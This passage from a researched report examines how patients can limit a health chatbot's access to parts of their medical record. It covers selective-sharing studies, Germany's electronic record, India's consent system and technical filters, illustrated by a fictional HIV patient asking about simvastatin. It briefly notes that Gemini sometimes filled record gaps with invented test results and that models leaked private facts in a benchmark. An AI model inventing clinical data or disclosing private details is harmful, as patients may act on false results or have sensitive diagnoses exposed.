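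If a company relies on a patient's consent to use her health data to answer her questions, the GDPR would generally require it to ask again before using that data for training. OpenAI does not offer Health in the EU, and its American users do not get that protection.

Users can still prevent training by turning off "Improve the model for everyone", but the setting also applies to their other ChatGPT conversations. Under the July terms, the woman could let OpenAI train on her recipe chats but not on her conversations about her hospital record. OpenAI's help page no longer describes a way to choose separately.

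## Should patients be able to share only part of their record?

Supporters of selective sharing argue that many patients want it, and that some will refuse to share anything if they have to share their whole record. Critics, many of them clinicians, argue that advice based on an incomplete record can be dangerous and that few patients use detailed settings. Most of the evidence comes from studies of what patients let researchers or their own doctors see, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy.

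### What patients share with researchers

Selective sharing is older than electronic records. Shteyler (2015) points out in *Should patients be able to limit doctor access to medical records?* that patients used to control how much each healthcare provider knew about them. A doctor who wanted another doctor's notes needed a signed form specifying what the patient was comfortable sharing.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Perspectives About Decisions to Share Medical Data and Biospecimens for Research*, gave 1,246 patients at two academic medical centres in Southern California a similar choice about which of their data and biological samples researchers could use. The most detailed form listed 59 items, from allergies to income. For each item, patients could accept or refuse researchers at their own institution, at non-profit institutions and at for-profit ones. The choices were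 real, because the medical centres followed them during the study.

Of the patients, 955 (76.6%) withheld at least one item from at least one type of researcher, and the other 291 (23.4%) shared everything with everyone. The 955 include 46 people (3.7% of all patients) who shared nothing. The remaining 909 (73%) made choices that an all-or-nothing form does not allow. Kim and colleagues argue that if such a form is the only option, a patient who objects to sharing a single item may withdraw her whole record, even from studies that don't need that item.

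However, many of the 909 cared more about who would get their data than about which data they shared. Researchers at the patients' own institution got every item from 836 patients. These included the 291 who shared everything with everyone, so the other 545 withheld data only from outsiders. The remaining 364 of the 909, or 29% of all the patients, shared some items with their own institution and withheld others.

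For-profit researchers may be the closest comparison to a chatbot company. With them, 590 patients (47%) shared nothing, and at most 365 (29%) shared only part of the list. These figures suggest that a sizeable minority of patients want to share part of a record with any one recipient, fewer than the 73% that the headline result might imply. Patients might share more with a chatbot because it gives them an answer, whereas research rarely benefits them directly.

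The items that patients withheld were not always the obvious ones:

| Item | Shared with no researchers | Shared with all three types |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 6.3% | 45.9% |
| Allergies | 7.2% | 43.3% |
| Tests for sexually transmitted diseases | 9.1% | 39.3% |
| Mental health conditions | 9.6% | 40.2% |
| Conditions outside the sensitive categories | 10.0% | 40.2% |
| Pregnancy history | 14.6% | 38.3% |
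| Telephone number | 15.5% | 29.9% |
| Sexual life | 15.6% | 37.1% |

Patients withheld mental health conditions from researchers about as often as ordinary illnesses. This is partly because about half the patients had a simpler form, with 18 broad categories, that did not let them separate a mental illness from other conditions.

Other research also suggests that the sensitivity of the data is a poor guide to what people will share. *Ethical issues in biomedical research using electronic health records*, a review by Piasecki, Walkiewicz-Żarek and colleagues (2021), describes an experiment in which 3,064 US adults judged scenarios about the use of their health information. The purpose of the use carried 63.4% of the weight in their decisions, the type of organisation 32.6%, and the sensitivity of the data only 3.1%. But the experiment compared a general medical history with a genetic test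 for cancer risk, and people might react more strongly to a record of addiction or HIV.

If these results hold for chatbots, a single switch labelled "sensitive data" would miss much of what patients care about. A woman might not mind ChatGPT reading about her depression to answer a question, but object to OpenAI training a model on the conversation. She would need to control how her data is used as well as which data she shares.

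Kim and colleagues also found that patients shared less when they had to tick each item they wanted to share than when they had to untick the items they wanted to keep private. The number of choices mattered much less, as patients made similar decisions with 18 categories and with 59 items. Of the 850 who answered a follow-up survey, 34% said a detailed form made them more willing to share, and 3% said it made them less willing. A chatbot company could therefore probably offer about a dozen categories instead of a switch for every type of test.

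Surveys show even stronger support for control. *Patients' support for health information exchange* (Esmaeilzadeh and Sambasivan, 2017) reviewed 36 studies of how patients feel about providers exchanging their records electronically. In one, a telephone survey of 170 people in New York's Hudson Valley, 78% wanted to select which parts of their records could be shared, and 86% wanted to check who had viewed them. But it is easy to say yes to more control in a telephone survey, and people may not use it when they have to work through the settings themselves.

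### When patients could block their own doctors

In a trial reported in *Patient Preferences in Controlling Access to Their Electronic Health Records*, Schwartz, Caine and colleagues tested what patients do when their choices affect their own care. They recruited 105 patients at a primary care clinic in Indianapolis between August and December 2013. The patients used a computer program to choose which of the clinic's doctors, nurses and other staff could see their electronic records. They could hide the whole record or only the data from certain years. They could also hide any of five sensitive types of information: sexually transmitted infections, HIV, sexual health and pregnancy, drug and alcohol use, and mental health. The clinic's record system applied their choices for five months.

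Sixty patients (57%) let everyone on the list see their whole record. The other 45 limited at least one person's access, but 36 of them did so only by blocking the entire record. The other nine hid part of their record from someone and left the rest visible. Nearly all the patients had a reason to consider this, since 104 of the 105 had information in at least one of the five sensitive categories.

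Most of the Indianapolis patients who set limits chose which people could see their records rather than which types of data to share, as did many of the Californian patients. Chatbot users can already do something similar by connecting their records to one company and not another. Current products don't let them choose which types of data to share, but on this evidence, that is the setting patients used least.

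But the program made it easier to block everything, which took a single tick. A patient worried about one diagnosis and unsure which category it came under might have hidden everything. Sixteen patients blocked all the participating doctors from their whole record, and Schwartz and colleagues wondered whether some had misread the screen and thought they were granting access. The researchers gave patients little explanation of what the record contained and did not ask why they made their choices. With clearer information, more patients might have hidden only part of their record.

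Patients seemed to value the choice even if they did not use it. About 97% said the process made them more comfortable with staff seeing their records, including at least 57 of the 60 who had set no limits. They may have said so partly to please the researchers, who paid them $50 each and asked the question straight after they chose. All of them attended one clinic serving mainly poor patients, and most had known their doctors for some time, so they might have chosen differently about sharing records with a technology company.

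### Why clinicians want the whole record

*Provider Responses to Patients Controlling Access to their Electronic Health Records* (Tierney, Alpert et al., 2015) reports a survey of staff in the same trial whose access patients could restrict. Of those surveyed, 54% agreed that patients should control who sees their information, but 71% felt that the quality of care would suffer, and 58% believed that restrictions could harm their relationships with patients. The trade publication Healthcare Innovation reported that some staff objected strongly because they did not want to be responsible for unsafe care.

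The trial was too small and too short to show whether hiding data harmed anyone. Clinicians' descriptions of what could go wrong are more informative. For *Behavioral Health Professionals’ Perceptions on Patient-Controlled Granular Information Sharing (Part 2)*, Ivanova, Tang and colleagues (2022) held four focus groups with 28 staff at two US clinics for patients with mental illness. Five were doctors or nurse practitioners, and the rest included counsellors, nurses and case managers.

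The participants' main concern was safety, which came up in 55 of the 99 comments that the researchers analysed from the opening and closing discussions. One participant gave the example of MAO inhibitors, a group of antidepressants that can be fatal when combined with certain painkillers. A patient who hides her antidepressant may not know that it affects which painkiller is safe. The woman with epilepsy could run the same kind of risk if she hid her treatment for opioid dependence from a chatbot.

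The researchers then showed the groups a real patient's record without mentioning that she had hidden parts of it. In 26 of 32 comments on the subject (81%), participants recognised that something was missing. Most of the remaining comments came from people who were used to incomplete records and saw nothing unusual. After the researchers revealed the hidden items, participants said in 33 of 48 comments that they needed to know them. One participant doubted that a therapist's standard assessment would have uncovered them all.

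These figures count comments, not people, so one participant could contribute several. The clinics also treated people whose illnesses and medicines can make missing information more dangerous than it would usually be for someone asking about a sprained ankle.

The groups also doubted that patients could judge what was relevant. In an earlier study, the patient had classified a suicide attempt as "other information" instead of mental health, explaining that she "took a whole bunch of pills". Participants often could not follow patients' reasons for sorting their data as they had. This is a problem for any privacy setting that works by category. A patient who switched off "mental health" in an app might not realise that this also hid her overdose, or that the emergency department's notes still described it.

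Another objection is that detailed settings take up everyone's time but benefit only a few. The staff in the focus groups expected to spend a lot of time explaining the choices, and said that someone hearing voices would not have the patience to read a list of definitions. In Indianapolis, about one patient in 12 hid only part of a record. If every chatbot user had to work through 59 switches before asking about a rash, many would probably accept whatever settings the company suggested.

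A company could put the detailed sharing settings on an optional screen that people could ignore if they didn't want them. A setting can be valuable even if few people use it. A woman hiding an abortion from a shared account may need the option far more than 11 other people need a shorter menu.

### Missing data and people who refuse

Patients who cannot hide part of their record may keep information out of it, though the safety argument assumes they will share everything. Esmaeilzadeh and Sambasivan's review includes a survey of 3,959 US adults, who were more likely to withhold medical information if they felt they knew little about how their records were used. In another survey, of 4,753 adults, patients whose provider kept electronic records were more likely to have withheld something over privacy concerns. The review also cites evidence that some people avoid or stop treatment if they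 think their records are not confidential enough.

These are associations and do not show that granular control would make people more open. But a fact that a patient never tells her doctor is unavailable to everyone who treats her later. If she tells the doctor but hides it from other staff, it stays in the record and someone can still find it in an emergency.

In the Google study, a short summary helped about as much as the full record, so a patient who would otherwise share nothing could gain a good deal by sharing a few relevant facts. But someone who would have shared everything could get a worse answer by leaving out a medicine. Whether selective sharing improves advice overall depends on how many patients are in each group, which neither the Californian nor the Indianapolis study was designed to measure.

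A warning that data are missing could reduce the danger. In Indianapolis, staff saw no such warning. To see anything a patient had hidden, they had to press a button labelled "Break Glass", which overrode the patient's choices. They pressed it 102 times in six months, but 92 of those were for patients outside the study. Among the 43 patients who had hidden data and came back to the clinic, staff used the override for only six. Staff may have used it so rarely because they respected patients' wishes, managed without the data, or did not know that anything was missing.

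Warning providers that a patient has hidden data reveals something about that data. A dentist who sees that a patient has hidden her mental health data, for example, can guess that she has some. The European Health Data Space avoids this by not telling providers that anything is hidden, although they may then assume that the record is complete. A compromise is to tell every user of the system that any record may have gaps, which is usually true even when patients hide nothing.

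A chatbot probably needs a clearer warning than a doctor does that part of a record is missing. The professionals in the focus groups said they would ask the patient about a suspicious gap, for example if someone with schizophrenia appeared to take no medicine for it, but Gemini sometimes filled gaps with invented test results. If the software marked the record as incomplete, the chatbot could say so in its answer and ask about the missing information.

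The focus groups also wanted an emergency override. In a survey of 800 New York State residents that Esmaeilzadeh and Sambasivan reviewed, most thought doctors should be able to see records in an emergency without asking. Doctors need this power mainly because a patient may be unconscious. A chatbot's user is normally conscious, so the company does not need to overrule her. The chatbot can explain why it needs information about her medicines and let her decide whether to share it.

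Clinicians also have a stronger claim to the whole record than a chatbot company. They are responsible for the patient's care and have a professional duty of confidentiality, while a consumer chatbot is usually outside HIPAA. And a patient who hides her psychiatric history from ChatGPT can still discuss it with her doctor, who may notice a problem that the chatbot missed. This is less reassuring if she uses the chatbot because she cannot see a doctor.

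The professionals' views changed somewhat during the sessions. The share of comments expressing mixed opinions rose from 21% at the start to 37% at the end, and one nurse said she now understood why a patient would not want to share everything. But participants reported more concern overall in surveys after the sessions than before. Besides an override, the professionals recommended simple explanations with examples, regular reviews of each patient's choices with a professional the patient trusts, and software to help patients sort their data.

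### Germany's electronic patient record

Germany has tried several levels of control nationally. Its electronic patient record (ePA) collects copies of documents from a patient's doctors and hospitals. Health insurers provide the record, and different practices can open it.

The first version, in January 2021, let patients share documents only in broad groups. According to lecture slides by Sören Deister on the University of Hamburg law faculty's website, patients could share all the documents from healthcare providers, all the documents they had uploaded themselves, or both. A patient who wanted her dentist to see a hospital letter about her jaw also had to let the dentist see any letters from her psychiatrist. Since January 2022, patients using the app or a new desktop version have been able to release or block each document individually.

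In November 2020, Ulrich Kelber, then the federal data protection commissioner, formally warned insurers not to launch the first version of the record without fine-grained control. In a letter, *Stellungnahme des Bundesamts für Soziale Sicherung zum Einsatz der elektronischen Patientenakte* (2020), the Bundesamt für Soziale Sicherung, which supervises many of the insurers, described considerable uncertainty among them after Kelber threatened sanctions. The record still launched in January with the coarse settings.

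Document-level control did not help everyone. Slides from the German digital industry association Bitkom (2021) listed the functions that only app users had: viewing the record, checking who had opened it, seeing which permissions they had given, and, from 2022, controlling access in detail. People who could not or did not want to use the app could not exercise these rights on their own.

Patients originally had to ask for a record, but since January 2025 insurers have created one for every member who does not object. Kelber (2023) argued in *Stellungnahme des Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit*, a statement to parliament on the draft law, that failing to object is not the same as consenting. Patients might stay silent because they feel overwhelmed, want to avoid the effort or do not know about the record. He wanted doctors to add only a limited set of data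 without consent. Anything else, especially information about HIV, mental illness or abortion, would need the patient's consent, and patients should be able to specify in detail what they agree to. He considered it inadequate that the draft only required doctors to remind patients of their right to object before adding such sensitive data.

His successor, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, still considers the controls too coarse. According to osna.fm's *Are Your Data Safe?*, patients can manage who has access to their data, but she says the settings are less precise than the European Health Data Space will require. She wants Germany to adopt the European standards early. She also wants her office to regain the veto over the record's design that changes to the law took away, according to heise online's *ePA shortcomings*. She made this demand after a stranger filed an objection to someone else's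 record with the insurer Barmer. Patients' control over a record also depends on the insurer checking who is exercising it.

Germany's psychiatric society takes a position between clinicians who want the whole record and patients who want to hide part of it. In *Stellungnahme der DGPPN zur Elektronischen Patientenakte für alle (ePA 3.0)*, Claus, Köhler and colleagues see benefits for psychiatric care and patients' autonomy, but also risks to confidentiality and a danger of stigma for people with mental illness. The society therefore supports the electronic record only if the government makes thorough corrections.

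More people may also get access to a record after a patient has accepted it. In July 2026, Rundschau Online's *Betriebsärzte sollen Zugriff auf E-Akte erhalten* reported that company doctors, who look after employees' health at work, might get full access, including to psychological findings. Patients could still control that access, but someone who had left her psychiatrist's letters visible because only her own doctors could see them would have to notice the change and update her settings.

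Nearly everyone has accepted a record, at least passively. According to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Elektronische Patientenakten füllen sich* (2026), by October 2026 insurers had set one up for just over 73 million of the 74.5 million people with statutory health insurance, and practices and hospitals were uploading three million documents a week. About 2% had no record. In an earlier survey by the commissioner's office, summarised by the consultancy Projekt 29, 7% said they had opted out. It is unclear why the survey figure is so much higher, though some respondents may have wrongly believed they had opted out.

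More than half of those who had opted out gave data protection and security as their main reason. This fits the argument that people refuse the whole record because of privacy concerns, but it does not show that more detailed settings would have changed their minds. In the same survey, 85% wanted to keep their record and 45% planned to use it actively within six months.

Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Analyse* (2026) reports on research from a university in Jena, which found that 21% of people with statutory insurance had tried to register for access to their record and that about half of those attempts had failed. So only about one in ten had the access needed to read or hide documents in the app.

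The health ministry does not plan to study whether patients view, correct or delete their data, according to a summary of the government's answers to parliament by Die Linke im Bundestag (2025), a left-wing opposition party's parliamentary group. Even if the ministry counted how many patients had hidden a document, a low number would be hard to interpret, because some patients who hid nothing would have been content to share everything, while others would have given up at the login screen.

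## How can a chatbot's access be limited to part of a record?

A chatbot needs limits at more than one point, whereas a patient in Germany who doesn't want her dentist to see a letter only needs the record system to block access to it. Some controls restrict what the chatbot can fetch, and others restrict how long the company may keep the data or what the chatbot may mention in an answer. Most existing techniques limit fetching but don't control data the company already has.

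### A question about simvastatin

Daniel, a fictional patient, has HIV. Once a day he takes a tablet that combines darunavir, which acts against the virus, with cobicistat, which slows the breakdown of darunavir. His hospital record contains the diagnosis, the tablet, regular measurements of the virus in his blood and notes from the HIV clinic. It also contains his cholesterol results and letters about a knee operation. A doctor at a walk-in clinic, who has not seen this record, prescribes simvastatin to lower his cholesterol. Daniel asks a chatbot whether the simvastatin is safe for him.

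The prescribing information from the manufacturer Lupin (2020) lists "HIV protease inhibitors" and "cobicistat-containing products" as contraindicated with simvastatin, meaning that patients should not take them together. These medicines strongly block CYP3A4, an enzyme that clears simvastatin from the body. Simvastatin then builds up and can damage the muscles, sometimes so badly that the kidneys fail. Ritonavir, a protease inhibitor that other HIV treatments use instead of cobicistat, carries the same risk. A later version of the label (Lupin, 2023) still contraindicates strong CYP3A4 inhibitors, including certain antiviral medicines.

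According to a label on the drug-information site NDCList, doctors should suspend simvastatin if a patient cannot avoid a short course of such a medicine. Daniel's HIV treatment is permanent, so he needs a different cholesterol medicine. He should not stop his HIV tablet.

The chatbot can miss the danger if Daniel withholds the tablet. But if he shares it and hides the diagnosis, anyone who looks it up can work out that he has HIV, because regulators have approved that combination only for HIV. Ritonavir alone would be more ambiguous, since it is also part of Paxlovid, a five-day treatment for Covid-19.

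### Uploading chosen documents

Daniel could download his record from the patient portal, pick one document, remove anything he wants to keep private and upload the edited copy. The chatbot company would see only that copy, and no intermediary would be involved. The company would still know whose account it came from.

His medicines list is the obvious choice, but it names both the tablet and the clinic that prescribed it. He could crop out the clinic's name. Covering it with a black box is riskier, because in some PDF files the text stays underneath and software can still read it.

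Suppose he also deletes the line with the HIV tablet. The chatbot now has a list headed "Current medicines" with no sign that anything is missing, so it may tell him that nothing on the list conflicts with simvastatin. This could be worse than sharing nothing, because without a list the chatbot would have to answer in general terms, and a good general answer would name HIV medicines among those to avoid.

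For this question, typing would probably work better than uploading. Daniel could write that he takes cobicistat and ask whether simvastatin is safe. That gives the chatbot the fact it needs without revealing his clinic, his test results or anything about his knee. But he has to know that cobicistat is the ingredient that matters.

### Permissions by type of data

With a connected record, the hospital's own computer can do the filtering. The FHIR standard divides a record into units called resources, such as prescriptions, conditions, allergies, documents and observations (which include lab results and blood pressure). In the United States, a list called USCDI sets out which data record systems must make available, as the National Law Review explains. A companion standard, SMART, handles permission:

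1. The chatbot or its intermediary sends Daniel to the hospital's sign-in page with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes. The scope "patient/MedicationRequest.rs", for instance, is a request to read and search his prescriptions.
2. Daniel signs in and sees the list. He approves all of it or, if the page lets him, only some.
3. The hospital's server issues an access token, a temporary digital key tied to the permissions he approved.
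4. The app presents the token with each request. If it asks for his conditions and the token covers only prescriptions, the server sends nothing.

Data that Daniel does not approve for sharing never leaves the hospital, so neither the intermediary nor the chatbot company can see it. Protection is weaker when the chatbot requests records by category from an intermediary, as Claude does through HealthEx, because the intermediary has already collected the rest.

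In 2020, ONC, the US health department office that certifies record software, adopted a requirement that certified systems be able to let patients grant access by individual resource type. A patient may therefore be able to limit access on the hospital's screen even if the chatbot doesn't offer that choice. But an app can still request every resource type, and a tired patient can approve the whole request.

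If Daniel approves only prescriptions, the chatbot can see that he takes an HIV tablet and can warn him. His diagnosis, viral measurements and clinic notes stay at the hospital. However, a prescription in FHIR format can include the prescribing doctor's name and the reason for prescribing, so the chatbot may still receive the word "HIV".

If he refuses access to prescriptions, the chatbot misses the combination unless it asks about his medicines. The standard scopes give him no practical way to withhold just one medicine. Version 2 of SMART allows narrower permissions, such as lab results without other observations, but that would not separate his cholesterol from his viral measurements, because both are lab results.

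### Sensitivity labels

Labels allow finer distinctions because they attach to single entries. A clinician or a program gives an entry a label, such as "restricted" or "related to HIV". The patient or the law sets a rule for entries with that label, and the hospital's software applies it before sending anything. Daniel could then share his cholesterol results and withhold his viral measurements, although both are lab results.

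How well this method works depends on what the software labels. If it labels only the diagnosis, the chatbot can still infer from the tablet that Daniel has HIV. If it labels everything connected with HIV, the tablet is hidden too and the chatbot can miss the contraindication. A letter from his knee surgeon may also mention HIV in a line about his medical history. The software will then either withhold the whole letter, remove the line or fail to detect it.

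A label can also disclose a diagnosis, as when a hospital sends an entry labelled "HIV" and relies on the recipient to respect the label. The hospital can avoid this by filtering the record before sending it.

US certification rules have included two criteria for labels, which they call security tags. One tests whether software can send a tagged summary of a patient's care, and the other tests whether it can receive one. ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, including these two, according to Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*.

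The final rule was much milder, removing 14 criteria and revising seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*) while leaving the other 39 intact (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). At least 20 of the proposed removals therefore did not happen, so the proposal is a poor guide to whether the label criteria survived.

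The two criteria still applied in early December 2026. ONC scheduled the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), for publication on 28 October. Most of it takes effect 60 days later, and a few parts take effect on 1 January 2027. Software developers who rely on the two criteria should check the table of final changes linked from ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* to see whether the criteria continue into 2027.

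The outcome has limited importance for chatbots because the two criteria concern an older document format that providers use to send summaries to each other, not the FHIR connections that chatbots use. The criteria also test only whether software can handle labels and do not require hospitals to label anything. ONC plans to build future requirements on FHIR, and the final rule mentions the Model Context Protocol, the standard through which Claude requests records. A requirement for labels on those connections would help Daniel more than the existing criteria do.

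### India's consent requests

India's national health-data network, the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission, sets limits on access in the request for records. An organisation that wants a patient's records sends a request to the patient's consent app. The request states the purpose, the types of record (such as prescriptions or discharge summaries), the date range of the records, how often the organisation may fetch them, and when it must erase them. The patient can narrow the request, approve it or refuse it. The hospital then encrypts the approved records and sends them to the organisation. The service that manages the consent does not see their contents.

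Under this design, a chatbot company would first have to join the network as an approved recipient. Daniel could then approve his prescriptions from the past year, let the company fetch them once, and have it erase them the next day. During that day, the chatbot would see the HIV tablet and could warn him about simvastatin. His diagnostic reports and consultation notes would stay hidden from it.

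Limiting access by date can leave out a medicine the person still takes. Someone who has taken the same tablet for years may think of it as old information. If Daniel's clinic last prescribed his long-term tablet in January and he shares only the past three months of his record, the chatbot receives his new simvastatin prescription but not the earlier one for the medicine that makes simvastatin dangerous.

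The erase date is also a weaker protection than the filter on record types. The hospital enforces the filter by not sending the data, but the recipient has to carry out the deletion, and Daniel has no direct way to check that every copy is gone.

### Fetching only what a question needs

A chatbot with permission to read a whole record can be set up to read only the parts relevant to a question. In one common method, software splits the record into short passages, compares each with the question, and adds the closest matches to the prompt, the text that the model receives. The model does not receive the rest of the record, but whoever runs the search has access to all of it. This method hides nothing from the chatbot company if the company holds a synced copy of the record.

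A search of Daniel's record for passages similar to "Is simvastatin safe for me?" might return his cholesterol results and the walk-in clinic's prescription. It could miss an entry for darunavir and cobicistat, which shares few words with the question. A rule that retrieves the full list of current medicines for any question about a medicine would be safer.

The benchmark *LUNAR* gives some idea of how much the selection matters. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) generated 12 weeks of app activity for each of 150 artificial users, basing the patterns on anonymised real logs. The logs covered clothing, food, housing and travel, not medical records. Nineteen language models answered 300 everyday questions from these users, and another model, GPT-5.1, scored from 1 to 5 how well each answer drew on the user's history.

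| Model | Full logs | Only the relevant entries | Automatic retrieval | Condensed memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 3.90 | 4.02 | 3.13 | 2.90 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3.83 | 4.07 | 3.15 | 2.97 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3.11 | 3.39 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.56 | 3.12 | 2.58 | 2.24 |

All 19 models did better with only the relevant entries than with the full logs. This supports data minimisation, but the researchers had identified those entries in advance, which a real product cannot do. When software had to find the entries, 16 of the 19 models did worse than with the full logs. Summarising the logs into short memories lowered the scores further.

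Answering many of the questions required facts from more than one part of a user's life. When the researchers supplied evidence from only one part, every model's score fell. Kimi-K2.6 dropped the furthest, from 4.14 to 3.11. Daniel's question is of this kind, because the danger appears only when the prescriptions from the walk-in clinic and the HIV clinic are considered together. However, the scores measure how personal an answer was, not whether medical advice was safe.

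### Software that recommends what to share

Maiyya, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *HEALTH+*, propose a system that would choose for the patient which parts of a record to share. They describe a woman with a herniated disc (a damaged cushion between the bones of the spine) and obsessive compulsive disorder. The technician who scans her back needs her doctor's referral but not her psychiatric history. Her family doctor might need both, because the disorder and its treatment can affect her other care.

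In the proposed system, the patient uploads her records in any format, without having to sort them. Software extracts details such as dates, test values and doctors' names, and stores everything in encrypted form. When she types something like "visiting an MRI scanning lab for disc herniation", a model recommends which records to share. It would learn which records matter for which conditions. Each hospital would train the model on its own data and pass on what the model learned instead of the patients' records.

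Such a system would hide the unselected records from the recipient, and encryption would hide all the records from the company that rents out the storage. The operator of HEALTH+ would still have to read everything, so the patient would have to trust one more organisation. The paper sets out a design and research problems, but does not show how often the recommendations would be right.

Daniel's case shows that linking records to conditions can leave out medicines that matter for drug safety. In the paper's example, the rule for a herniated disc covers scans, related medicines and physiotherapy plans, but not psychiatric records. A similar rule for high cholesterol would select Daniel's blood tests and heart medicines but leave out his HIV treatment. The system would need a separate rule for questions about drug safety, because the answers depend on every medicine a patient takes.

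The idea was to help patients share records with health professionals, but a similar program could help them choose which parts of a record to share with a chatbot. It could recommend sharing Daniel's medicines list and explain why, and he could then decide whether the warning was worth the disclosure.

### Removing details from the prompt

A separate program can edit the question before it leaves the patient's phone or browser. The program looks for personal details, then deletes each one, replaces it with a general term or leaves it alone. The chatbot company receives only the edited text.

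Generalising suits Daniel well. The program could replace the name of his tablet with "a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor", which is enough for the chatbot to warn him about simvastatin. This description does not point only to HIV, because some antibiotics and antifungal medicines are also strong CYP3A4 inhibitors. He would lose some detail, since the choice and dose of an alternative statin can depend on the exact HIV medicine, but he could ask a pharmacist about that.

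Chatbots often need fewer personal details than people give them. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) searched for the least revealing version of each prompt that still produced a good answer. They used ordinary chatbot conversations as well as legal and medical exam questions. Their method could delete 85.7% of the sensitive details with GPT-5, but only 19.3% with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. A more capable model seems better able to answer well without the deleted details.

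An app may not achieve those figures, because the search tried different versions of a prompt and compared the results, whereas a privacy filter has to decide what to remove before it sends anything. When the researchers asked language models to predict what to remove, the models tended to generalise details that they could have deleted, and so shared too much. Averages can also hide the loss of a single crucial fact. A filter could safely remove most of the details in Daniel's question and still cause harm by removing the mention of the tablet.

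People can check the edits themselves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *Rescriber*, a browser extension that highlights personal information in a prompt and lets the user delete or generalise it. Their 12 participants disclosed less unnecessary information when they used it. They rated a version that used Llama 3 8B, a model small enough to run on some personal computers, about as highly as one that used GPT-4o. The study was small, and participants judged privacy, not the safety of medical advice.

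### Processing on the user's own device

If Daniel downloads the model and his records to his phone and runs the chatbot entirely there, it can use his full record without sending any of it to a company. This keeps the record from the chatbot company, from hackers who break into that company and from lawyers who demand the company's chat logs. A partner who knows his PIN could still read the record and the conversation, and an automatic backup could copy the conversation to another company's servers.

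But models small enough to run on a phone are weaker than the best online ones. *PAPILLON* (2025) combines the two. A small local model rewrites the user's request to remove private details and sends it to a stronger online model, then uses the reply to write the final answer. The best version kept answer quality high for 85.5% of requests, but 7.5% of the private details still reached the online model. The requests came from general chatbot use, so the results may not hold for medical records.

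Daniel's question may not need a large model. An app on his phone could find the problem by checking his medicines against a stored table of dangerous combinations. The app could then send an online chatbot a general question about alternatives to simvastatin for people who take CYP3A4 inhibitors. This would work only if the table were up to date and Daniel's list of medicines were complete.

### Working out what the patient hid

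A filter can remove the word "HIV" from a record and still leave the diagnosis easy to infer. Daniel's medication and viral load results each reveal it, and a clinic's name may too. The patient may not recognise these as clues, and a setting labelled "conditions" does not cover them.

Free text makes the problem harder. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone who knew a few harmless facts about a person could use them to find that person's entry in a set of "sanitised" texts and learn more. By their measure, one of the tools they tested, Microsoft's Azure service for removing personal identifiers, failed to protect 74% of the information in the patient descriptions from MedQA's exam questions.

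The questions describe invented patients in unusual detail, so the figure does not estimate the share of real people whom an attacker could identify. Removing names was also never meant to hide a diagnosis. But the result shows why patients should not rely on an identifier filter to hide an illness. People can make these inferences too, as staff in the focus groups did when they noticed gaps in a psychiatric record.

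Daniel can make the inference harder by removing more clues, but he may remove useful information with them. His viral measurements aren't needed for this question, so he can leave them out, but if he leaves out the tablet he could miss the warning. Describing the tablet only as "a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor" comes closest to keeping the useful information while hiding the clue. That description still narrows the possibilities, though, and someone who also saw regular visits to an infectious-disease clinic could probably make the inference anyway.

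Limiting what a chatbot can fetch also cannot prevent it from saving its inferences as new data. If the chatbot works out that Daniel has HIV and saves this to memory, his account contains the diagnosis even though he never shared it.

### Limits on keeping and mentioning

Disconnecting a record stops the chatbot from fetching more of it but doesn't delete what the chatbot has already fetched. Since March 2024, certified US record systems have needed the ability to cut off an authorised app within an hour of a patient's request (ONC, *Overview and Key Dates*, 2024). They can do this by cancelling the app's access token or by using tokens that expire within an hour.

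A limit can also restrict what the chatbot mentions. Suppose Daniel asks it to write to his manager about taking a morning off for a hospital appointment. The chatbot may need to know the time of the appointment, but it should not mention HIV. The company that runs the chatbot already holds that information, so this limit protects Daniel only from other people who read the message.

Language models do not follow such limits reliably. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks using artificial user profiles, each with more than 100 facts, only some of which were appropriate to share for a given task. GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of the facts inappropriately after one task and 9.6% after 40. Running each prompt five times raised the figure to 25.1%. Rare leaks in single messages can therefore add up over months of use, though newer models may do better.

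LUNAR also used GPT-5.1 to score what the models mentioned. Answers got lower marks if they listed a user's habits at length, brought in irrelevant facts, gave exact times and places or drew conclusions about the user's personality. All the models had read the full logs, so these scores measure how tactful the answers were, not how much data the models received.

Ten of the 19 models scored above 3 out of 5 for personalisation, and six of those ten also scored above 3 for privacy. Gemini Flash had the highest personalisation score, 3.90, but did not score above 3 for privacy. Kimi-K2.6 scored 3.83 for personalisation and also scored above 3 for privacy. A chatbot can therefore give a personal answer without reciting the user's history, although across all 19 models, the less personal ones tended to score better on privacy.

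The AI judge is a reason for caution about these results. Three people checked 40 of the answers, and the judge's rankings agreed with theirs 71.1% of the time on privacy and 76.6% on personalisation. Its privacy judgements on remarks about someone's shopping may also be a poor guide to what a patient with HIV would find intrusive.

### Warning that data may be missing

Whichever technique Daniel uses, the chatbot needs a warning that his medicines list may be incomplete. If every connected record carried the same general warning, it would not reveal that he has hidden anything.

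The chatbot then has to act on it. In Daniel's case, it could refuse to call simvastatin safe on the basis of a partial list. It could name the groups of medicines that patients must not combine with simvastatin, including some treatments for HIV and for fungal and bacterial infections, and ask whether he takes any of them. If he answered yes, without saying which one, the chatbot would know enough to tell him not to start simvastatin before speaking to a pharmacist or doctor.

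He could also keep the answer to himself and not take the new tablets. But he would have to recognise his own medicine in the list, and its box may show a brand name such as Rezolsta in much larger letters than the word "cobicistat".

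## Can people with low digital literacy make an informed choice about their data?

There seems to be no published study in which people with low digital literacy chose which of their medical records a chatbot could see. The nearest evidence concerns phone permissions, an early personal health record and ordinary chatbot conversations. It suggests that many people with little schooling, and many graduates, could not make an informed choice with today's settings. Some people who seem careless about privacy are protecting their information from a relative who uses the same phone, a risk that most settings don't address.

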